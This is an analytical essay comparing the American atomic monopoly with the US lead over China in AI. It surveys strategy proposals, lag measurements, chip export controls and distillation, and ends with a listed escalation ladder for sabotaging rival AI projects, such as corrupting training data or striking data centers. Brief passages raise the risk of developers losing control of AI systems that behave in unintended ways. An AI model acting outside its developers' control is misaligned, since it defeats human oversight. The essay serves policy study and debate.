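In hindsight, the United States would have risked little by postponing Mike for some months. The Soviets did not have a superbomb until 1955, and in 1952 they had not thought of the design the Americans were about to test. A standstill would have preserved an American lead in knowledge. Acheson could not have known this, since American intelligence had learned nothing about the Soviet program. The American lead would also have made the offer less attractive to Moscow, which would have had to give up testing the Layer Cake and trust that the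 Americans were not already ahead.

Stalin died on 5 March 1953, four months after the Mike test. If Truman had delayed the test until that spring, new leaders in both countries could have considered a ban before anyone had exploded a superbomb. In March 1954 Georgi Malenkov, the Soviet premier, said publicly that a new world war with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilization. That suggests his government was more open to an offer of a ban than Stalin's had been. But he spoke less than two weeks after the Bravo test, and he might not have reached that view without the American tests.

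## What writers on AI conclude from the loss of the monopoly

Truman's advisers argued over whether the United States should restore its lost advantage, learn to live without it, or bargain over it. Writers on the American lead over China in AI argue over much the same choices. Some cite the years 1945 to 1949, while others make arguments that resemble those of Strauss, Lilienthal or the GAC without mentioning the atomic monopoly.

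Most of these writers are thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of tasks, or about superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all of them. The AI lead is how far ahead, in time, one country's best systems are of another's.

### Widen the lead while it lasts

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued early on that a lead in AI matters. He expects superintelligence to pack decades of military research into a few years. His example of what such a gap can do is the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and could even let the country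 ahead destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy used them.

His other reason is safety. Developers may need to stop, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control what they are building. A country that is two years ahead can do this and keep its lead, but a country that is two months ahead probably won't stop. Aschenbrenner also expects treaties to fail in a close race, because a country that cheated for a few months might win outright. He argues that the arms treaties of the 1980s were more stable because they left both sides with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation.

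Aschenbrenner takes his precedent from the later non-proliferation system, in which countries got help with peaceful atomic energy in exchange for not building bombs. He does not discuss the monopoly years. The closest thing to his proposed offer to China in those years was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which Stalin rejected although only the United States had the bomb. Aschenbrenner could answer that Stalin expected to catch up, while China would know that it had lost. His plan therefore needs a lead that China believes it can never close.

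The AI company Anthropic's paper *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, puts the American lead at several months or more and describes two possible futures. In the one Anthropic wants, the lead has grown to between 12 and 24 months by 2028, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for systems as good as the newest American ones. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and China gains the advantage by putting AI to use faster in its economy and army.

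Most of the difference between the two futures comes from compute, the advanced chips that developers need to train and run AI models. Anthropic cites an estimate that China's Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Another estimate is that tighter export controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry. Anthropic wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese firms from using American chips in foreign data centers, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's.

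Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic argues that a lead is good for safety. Companies in a close race may release models before testing them properly, and governments may be afraid to regulate. Anthropic also expects talks with China on AI safety to go better if the United States is far ahead.

Anthropic does not mention the atomic monopoly either. Its goal is close to that of Strauss, who urged his fellow commissioners in October 1949 to turn a shrinking advantage back into a commanding one. Strauss wanted to do this with a new weapon, but Anthropic mostly wants to keep a rival short of supplies, as Britain and the United States had tried to do by buying up rich uranium ore.

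About two weeks later, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI. He has studied more than ten technologies with many uses, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI spreads like this, a lead of a year or two in models will make little difference, and China, pushed by export controls, will have time to build its own chip industry. Ding also doubts that a large lead makes AI safer, and warns that stricter chip controls will make it harder to cooperate with China on safety.

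Anthropic's paper had argued that a government could put a new military capability into the field within weeks. That seems right for hacking. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which finds flaws in software. With its help, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. An attacker who had the model first could have exploited flaws like these. The claim is less convincing for shipyards or supply lines, where armed forces would have to reorganize and build things. Ding's history is a good reason to doubt that a lead would quickly change the whole balance of power, but it does not show that a lead is harmless.

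Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen raise a different objection in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. They argue that a gap with China matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security, and that nuclear deterrence helps keep the country secure. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, and his case depends heavily on that forecast. If he is wrong, losing the lead would leave the United States with less money and influence but would probably not threaten its survival.

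### Expect rivals to prevent a monopoly

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, discuss the atomic monopoly in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a March 2025 article in TIME. They write that the monopoly lasted about four years before the Soviet Union reached parity. Each side could then destroy the other, and neither dared to strike first. They expect something similar with AI, because no major power would let a rival acquire a monopoly on superintelligence.

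*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the argument at greater length. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The TIME article combines MAIM with two other policies. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track uranium, and the United States would make more of its own chips so that it depended less on Taiwan. Hendrycks and Schmidt therefore still want the country to stay competitive, but they give up the hope of an advantage so large that no rival could counter it.

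"Superintelligence Strategy" compresses the history too much. The Soviet Union was far from nuclear parity in 1949, and mutual destruction became possible only years later. Truman also did not defend the monopoly by threatening to sabotage Soviet reactors. Because it relies on the threat of sabotage, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is closer to General Groves's idea of destroying untrusted countries' atomic plants than to the deterrence that followed.

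In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Mazarr makes a similar criticism. He argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could win by striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides would always be ready to strike first. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that spies could tell a president when to attack, since AI progress has no obvious point at which it becomes dangerous.

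Supporters of MAIM can reply that sabotage need not mean bombing, because a covert operation might ruin a rival's training run. They can also argue that a government that expects permanent inferiority will consider sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as policy. The second argument is a better reason to expect sabotage than to rely on it to keep the peace.

### Treat the race as the danger

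Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman think the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. Their short article *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) opens with the atomic monopoly. The bomb gave the United States unparalleled influence for four years, they write, but the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even.

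*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the full argument against racing, without relying on the atomic monopoly. People who want to race assume that the first superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. They conclude that China would regard an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centers before the project was finished.

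They see only three ways to avoid that risk. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but very large data centers are hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could slow down for safety.

Winning the AI race would also be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage probably requires extremely fast progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control the system. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies could also overpower Congress and the courts.

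They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

These numbers determine how much trust a country needs to hold back. If the other side holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman therefore think even imperfect verification would be enough.

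But the answer depends on how much a country gains by racing alone. The table keeps their other numbers and changes only this one.

| Value of racing alone | Holding back is better if the chance that the other side holds back is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | No chance is high enough |

If racing alone is worth more than 10, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, the game that Field thought von Neumann had in mind. Katzke and Futerman disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about how dangerous it is to win. They give racing alone a low value because they think the winner might provoke a war, lose control of its AI system or lose its democracy. Aschenbrenner would give it a much higher value because he thinks a country with a two-year lead could manage most of these dangers.

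Katzke and Futerman show how a government might build an AI system despite knowing the risk. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build the system unless it can be persuaded that China is holding back.

Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties, that cheating would be too tempting, also applies here. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers, which other countries could detect from their construction and power use. They admit that verification would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. They also expect inspectors to be able to tell such a project from civilian AI. This looks doubtful now, because the companies closest to superintelligence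 develop their most advanced models partly to sell them.

### Offer China a deal while the United States is ahead

The historian Niall Ferguson uses the dates most directly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, published on 2 June, Ferguson (2026) writes that the world is entering a period like the one between August 1945 and August 1949, though he calls the analogy imperfect. This places the present at the start of the monopoly, whereas most of the comparison with 1949 concerns what happens when a lead disappears.

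Ferguson's main evidence is Anthropic's model Mythos, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that many organizations use to protect their networks. Anthropic expected others to match the model in six to 18 months. Until then, Ferguson argues, the United States has a powerful means of attack that China lacks. He also quotes Anthropic's goal of a 12- to 24-month lead, which he says would add to Beijing's worries.

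Ferguson fears that China will act before the gap widens. The most obvious target is Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. China might not have to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to stop it. Bauschard, an education writer, raised the same problem in September when he asked how China would respond to the overwhelming advantage that Anthropic's chief executive wants (Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*).

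Ferguson wants the United States and China to negotiate AI arms control now and to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading. He also wants companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He recognizes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its weapons until it had caught up in strategic forces. He argues that China has a reason to talk sooner because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack.

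But Stalin was behind and vulnerable in 1946, and he still turned down the Baruch Plan. Ferguson's best answer is that Truman's great self-restraint made it safer for Stalin to refuse, and that China has less reason to trust American restraint today. That may be true, but Holloway found that the monopoly made Stalin less willing to compromise because he was afraid of looking weak. Xi Jinping might react the same way, especially to an agreement that kept China permanently in second place.

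### Prepare to absorb the shock

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, propose a strategy that doesn't depend entirely on who reaches AGI first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defenses against new kinds of AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. An enemy would then have less to gain by attacking, and American leaders would have more options whatever happened.

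Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. The comparison also fits 1950, when radar, air defense and better-protected bases would have served the same purpose against the surprise attack that NSC-68 warned of.

Mazarr, who also works with RAND, proposes a similar plan called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would watch foreign progress closely, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and protect its data centers, power grids and other essential systems. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) also puts resilience at the core of a competitive AI strategy.

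Resilience might not help against a sudden breakthrough that let one country's AI defeat every defense the other had prepared. Mazarr replies that superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no country will suddenly be able to dominate the rest. A government could not safely rely on that forecast, but many of the defenses would be useful even if he were wrong, since a better-protected power grid is also safer from criminals and terrorists.

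This approach also conflicts with MAIM. If China relied on being able to sabotage American data centers, it might see efforts to protect them as preparation for a bid to dominate. Mazarr's mutual promise is meant to ease that fear, but he admits the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

### Slow down by agreement

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of American AI companies began asking for limits on their own work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was convinced partly by how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. He did not want to stop altogether because he thought a halt could leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers.

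Amodei turned the idea into principles for legislation in a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit on AI systems building their own successors. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit to itself.

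OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable AI may become. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people need such limits to stay in control. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

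The closest parallel from 1949 to OpenAI's plan is the worldwide pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed in the GAC's minority annex. In both cases, people who knew how to build a technology asked its other potential builders to accept a limit. But Fermi and Rabi wanted nations to renounce the Super, while OpenAI expects to keep building more capable systems. In that respect, its plan is closer to Acheson's temporary pause, except that progress would resume when the safeguards were ready rather than on a fixed date.

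The parties also differ. OpenAI addresses its proposal to AI companies, and an agreement among American ones would not bind their Chinese competitors. A violation would also be harder to detect. Fermi and Rabi could count on aircraft to pick up debris from a hydrogen bomb test, but a company can train and test a model without leaving such a trace. Amodei's inspectors could check American companies, but China would have to use its own inspectors or admit foreign ones, and Moscow refused foreign inspection in 1946.

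Dave Karpf objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down (Karpf 2026, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but does not think the industry should police itself. Amodei's call for legislation partly addresses the concern about self-policing, because a government would enforce the rules. Anthropic could still gain from rules that suited it better than its competitors.

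Gordon Dean's old objection also applies, since a country that holds back alone may give its rival the advantage. If the United States cut its rate of progress in half while China kept up the old American pace, a six-month lead would be gone in a year and a 24-month lead in four years. The lead might last longer in practice. Anthropic says that Chinese companies depend partly on copying American models and would therefore slow down too.

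Anthropic's two positions are consistent on this point, because a wide lead would give American companies time to be careful. But the measures needed to widen the lead, such as tighter chip controls, could make China less willing to join an agreement to slow down.

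## How far an AI lead resembles the atomic monopoly

The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs until August 1949. Chinese companies, by contrast, already build the same kind of AI systems as American companies, and their systems can do much the same work a few months after the American ones can. The American lead in AI is therefore a matter of degree, and there is no obvious date on which it would end.

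A lead in a single ability can come closer to a monopoly. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared how well different models could break into software. On a test built around flaws in the Chrome browser, Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57 per cent of the available points and GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when the Beijing company Z.ai released it that June. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, which are the numbers that training produces.

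A country can be well behind in AI and still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October test of the later GLM-5.3. The model took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Better American models did not by themselves protect those users. NSC-68 similarly addressed how many Soviet bombs would reach American targets, even though the American stockpile was far larger. The same reasoning applies to AI, because a rival's rank is a poor guide to what its systems can do.

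### How researchers measure the gap

Most measurements of the AI lead track how long Chinese models take to match a score that an American model has reached. For example, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one scale. The first American model to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind.

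Epoch's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. That range extends from below the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, to above the score of GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6. Errors probably push all the scores in the same direction, so the comparison is more reliable than the range suggests, but a single figure of this kind is still not reliable to the month.

Researchers choose different models and tests. Epoch has compared Chinese models with American ones and, more recently, open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the second comparison is a reasonable substitute for the first, although it leaves out Chinese companies' closed models. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests, some of them unpublished. AISI's *How Far Behind the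 Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, and its tests include simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step.

Artificial Analysis, the testing firm which published *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, has two indexes. Its Intelligence Index combines ten current tests, which the firm changes from time to time. Its Progress Index puts models from different years on a common scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index and counts from the day a model's weights became public.

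| Who measured | What they compared | Gap | Period or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months | July 2026 |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
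| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later | November and December 2026 |

Much of the disagreement arises because some tests are public and others are private. Developers can tune a model to a published test, and its questions may end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, puts open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

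CAISI's results show a similar contrast. On a public mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Tuning may explain only part of this contrast, because the mathematics test was too easy to reveal much of a gap between the models. Still, the private tests are probably the better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work.

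Stanford University's AI Index said that the gap had "effectively closed", and Business Today (2026) gives the American lead in March as 2.7 per cent. A percentage difference in scores doesn't measure time, though, and a lead of that size could easily amount to several months. On Epoch's scale, GPT-5.5 scores only about 5 per cent more than GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than eight months earlier.

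### Is the gap narrowing?

These figures show no steady trend. Epoch found that open-weight models were about three months behind in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had been for most of 2025. Epoch's October figure for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range. AISI also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

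The gap moves up and down because companies release models at intervals. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes it as resetting with every release cycle. The gap on Epoch's index averaged 8 points in early 2026 and was 5 points on 1 September.

The gap between the best open-weight and closed models swung more widely in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reports that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. She Zongming's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, reports that Artificial Analysis expected the model to cut the gap from 12 points to 3. American companies then released new models, and Moonshot did not. By 4 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind again, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot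 AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

A lag in months also may not show whether the lead is growing or shrinking. Mozilla fitted trends to data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. Open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, so closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long. But the length doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates had continued, the gap would have disappeared in about 11 months.

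The American rate has probably risen since then. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that since early 2026 OpenAI's base models had improved at predicting text about seven times as fast as in the previous four years.

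If the doubling time for the length of tasks closed models can complete has halved to 2.75 months, and open-weight models are still 4.4 months behind, closed models can complete tasks about three times as long as open-weight models can. The lead in ability would have grown a great deal even though the lag in months stayed the same. METR's evidence covers only American companies, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows whether they have sped up too.

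American officials faced the same difficulty after Joe-1. Their lead over the Soviet Union in number of bombs grew every year, but their lead in security shrank as American cities became less safe. A government has to decide which kind of lead it cares about before it can tell whether it is losing it.

### What would count as an AI Joe-1?

An atomic explosion either happens or does not, and debris from Joe-1 showed when the bomb had exploded and what it was made of. Writers at the Modern War Institute at West Point doubt that anything like the air filters of 1949 will detect the first superintelligence. They expect people to recognize it gradually and with much disagreement.

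Americans have already reacted to several Chinese models as if the lead had ended. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, caused the first shock, although by Raschka's measure a closed model had reached the same score 130 days earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused another in July 2026. Analysts cited in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) said the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

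A few days later, the British and American institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2 per cent at hacking, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A government that relaxed in July would have had to reconsider by October, when Moonshot's new model reportedly scored 81 per cent on a hacking test where K3 had scored 33 per cent (The Next Web, October 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The score rose even though Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the new model's training data.

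Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American officials can learn far more about it than they could about Joe-1, because they can test the model itself and had no Soviet bomb to examine in 1949. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and published a 21-page assessment about three weeks after the release.

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. American companies sometimes hold back their strongest systems, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The real American lead may therefore be longer than the lead between released models, but a Chinese company could also have a better model than any it has released.

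Even the American government may not know how far ahead American companies are. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers move faster. Congress's position is a little like that of Senator McMahon, who oversaw the atomic program without knowing how many bombs there were.

CNAS, a Washington research institute, also expects that AGI may not arrive in a single event or be visible from outside when it does. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States track both the inputs to AGI and when leading models pass important performance thresholds. Inputs such as chips, data centers and electricity use are easier to watch than a training run.

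Before Joe-1, the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA wrongly trusted its estimate of the Soviet uranium supply. An estimate of China's chip supply could mislead American officials in the same way if they assumed that Chinese companies with few chips could not build a strong model. This is a good reason to track both China's chip supply and the strength of its models.

Officials can also overestimate a rival. *Are you really in a race?* reports that in the late 1950s the CIA and the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960. A 1961 estimate put the actual number at four, when the United States had about forty. Fear of this imaginary "missile gap" had sped up the American program. These episodes suggest that officials should distrust a confident estimate of a secret program, whether it is high or low.

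In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster progress would make the uncertainty less dangerous. Kreps argues that the long period of guessing before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Brundage replies that speed itself leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. The two could agree on more openness, but METR's redacted evidence suggests that companies become more secretive as the race speeds up.

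### How the technology spreads

Britain and the United States tried to slow the Soviet Union by buying up uranium ore, and the United States is now trying to slow China by restricting advanced chips. Chinese companies got around earlier controls by renting chips in data centers abroad. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

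Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to such chips, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

Releasing models half as often might add three months to Moonshot's average lag. Suppose Moonshot is two months behind whenever it releases a model, and then falls another day behind every day until the next one. It would be five months behind on average with a release every six months, and eight months behind with a release every twelve. This estimate is probably too favorable to Moonshot, since a company with fewer chips would also tend to be further behind at each release. But other Chinese companies could release models in between Moonshot's, so the average lag for China as a whole might grow by less than three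 months.

Chips are a better target for controls than uranium ore was. The Soviets turned out to have more uranium than prewar surveys suggested, whereas China has to learn to make advanced chips, which few companies in the world can do. But American analysts took the success of the ore policy for granted, and officials could make the same mistake with chip controls. They need to look hard for evidence that the controls are failing, and a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro may be such evidence.

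Copying also plays a part, as it did in the 1940s. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, or training on the American models' outputs. Moonshot has attributed K3's progress to its own improvements in model design. She Zongming, who defends the Chinese companies, points out that K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. This is only weak evidence that Moonshot does not need distillation, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 and Moonshot could have used outputs it had collected earlier.

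*Are you really in a race?* claims that the Soviets could catch up within four years only because of espionage. Burr's estimate that spies saved them a year or two seems better founded. Fuchs helped most where the American design worked, and his account of the early Super kept Soviet physicists working on an unworkable hydrogen bomb design for years. Distillation probably works similarly. It can help a company catch up with others but is less useful for surpassing them. Preventing it would slow Chinese companies but not halt their progress.

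The open publication of weights has no real counterpart in 1949, when no government gave away working bombs. Anyone, including people in the United States, can download Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter model from its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone who wants the best model they can run themselves will therefore probably choose a Chinese one. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla, but a ban on American releases would not have stopped the Chinese ones.

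The United States might also try to copy China's technology if China took the lead. CNAS recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology in case China gets it first.

### What being first is worth

Aschenbrenner and others expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage. CNAS argues that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A government would have to use it for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and in some cases this might be unworkable. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI systems, and effects on politics. Some of these could leave the leading country weaker.

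The monopoly years support CNAS on this point. The United States spent most of them turning an invention into a usable force, and had few bombs or suitable aircraft until shortly before Joe-1. Even then, the Harmon committee doubted that bombing would stop the Soviet army. If putting a new AI system to use takes longer than a rival needs to match it, being first will bring little. Hacking tools may be usable within weeks, but new weapons and factories take years.

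Nuclear weapons also limit what a country can do with an AI lead. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike, or defend itself completely against them. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks and add other ways to deliver its weapons. So even a country with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear power.

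The atomic comparison is weakest where AI contributes to its own development, because a lead could then help create a larger one. An atomic bomb could not help design the next one, but METR thinks that most of Anthropic's recent speed-up probably comes from AI doing part of the research. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models may also pull ahead in some areas by training directly on feedback from their users.

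Chinese companies also use AI in their research, and they get tools as good as today's American ones some months later, so they could follow the same path with the same delay. That delay becomes decisive only if those few months contain an enormous amount of progress. Aschenbrenner's example was the technological gap of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War. To open a 20-year gap in four months, a country would have to advance 60 times as fast as before. METR estimates a factor of two for Anthropic's models, and new military equipment would still need to be tested and manufactured. Progress could still speed up much more later, but this is a reason to treat a decisive advantage as a forecast rather than something the present lead already provides.

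### Companies instead of a commission

Truman could decide on the hydrogen bomb in a seven-minute meeting because the government owned the whole program. No president has such control over AI, because private companies decide what to build, when to release it and whether to publish the weights. The American government can restrict chips, buy models and pass laws, but companies can still control who sees their internal data. METR, which evaluates AI models, saw Anthropic's data only because the company let it.

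Beijing's aims are also less clear than Stalin's were. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash program to build the same weapon. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming more important in Chinese policy but does not guide China's AI developers as it does Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. American companies may therefore be racing mainly against each other. If so, an agreement with China would remove only one of the pressures on them.

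Private ownership also makes an agreement harder to write. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, point out that civilian and military AI are often the same systems, so inspectors would have to examine both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to set standards, such as separate hardware, that would let outsiders tell military systems from civilian ones. The negotiators of 1946 had a simpler task because very few people wanted plutonium for anything other than bombs and reactors.

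In 1950, Truman ordered preparations to produce hydrogen bombs before anyone knew how to make one work, because his advisers feared that the Soviets might be ahead. A company that fears that a competitor has a better unreleased model is in much the same position, and may have only weeks to decide how to respond.

According to a Modern War Institute article, advanced AI also poses a control problem that Truman never had with atomic bombs. He could control the bombs by controlling the people who handled them, with guards, locks and a chain of command. The developers of an advanced AI system also have to control the system itself, which may behave in ways they did not intend.

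## Whether a state losing its AI lead would attack

General Orvil Anderson lost his command in 1950 after saying that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic plants in a week. The most similar AI plans are aimed at data centers and are framed as deterrence or contingency planning, not as calls for war. Their first steps are also much milder than bombing, and a government could take them without deciding to go to war.

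### From espionage to air strikes

MAIM relies on the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the steps a government could take as a ladder:

1. Spies get into the developer's messages, phones and offices to find out what it is building.
2. Hackers or blackmailed insiders secretly spoil the training run, for instance by corrupting the data or making chips fail more often.
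3. Hackers openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply, or delete its code.
4. Missiles or bombs hit data centers or the power plants that supply them.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centers at once, or to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

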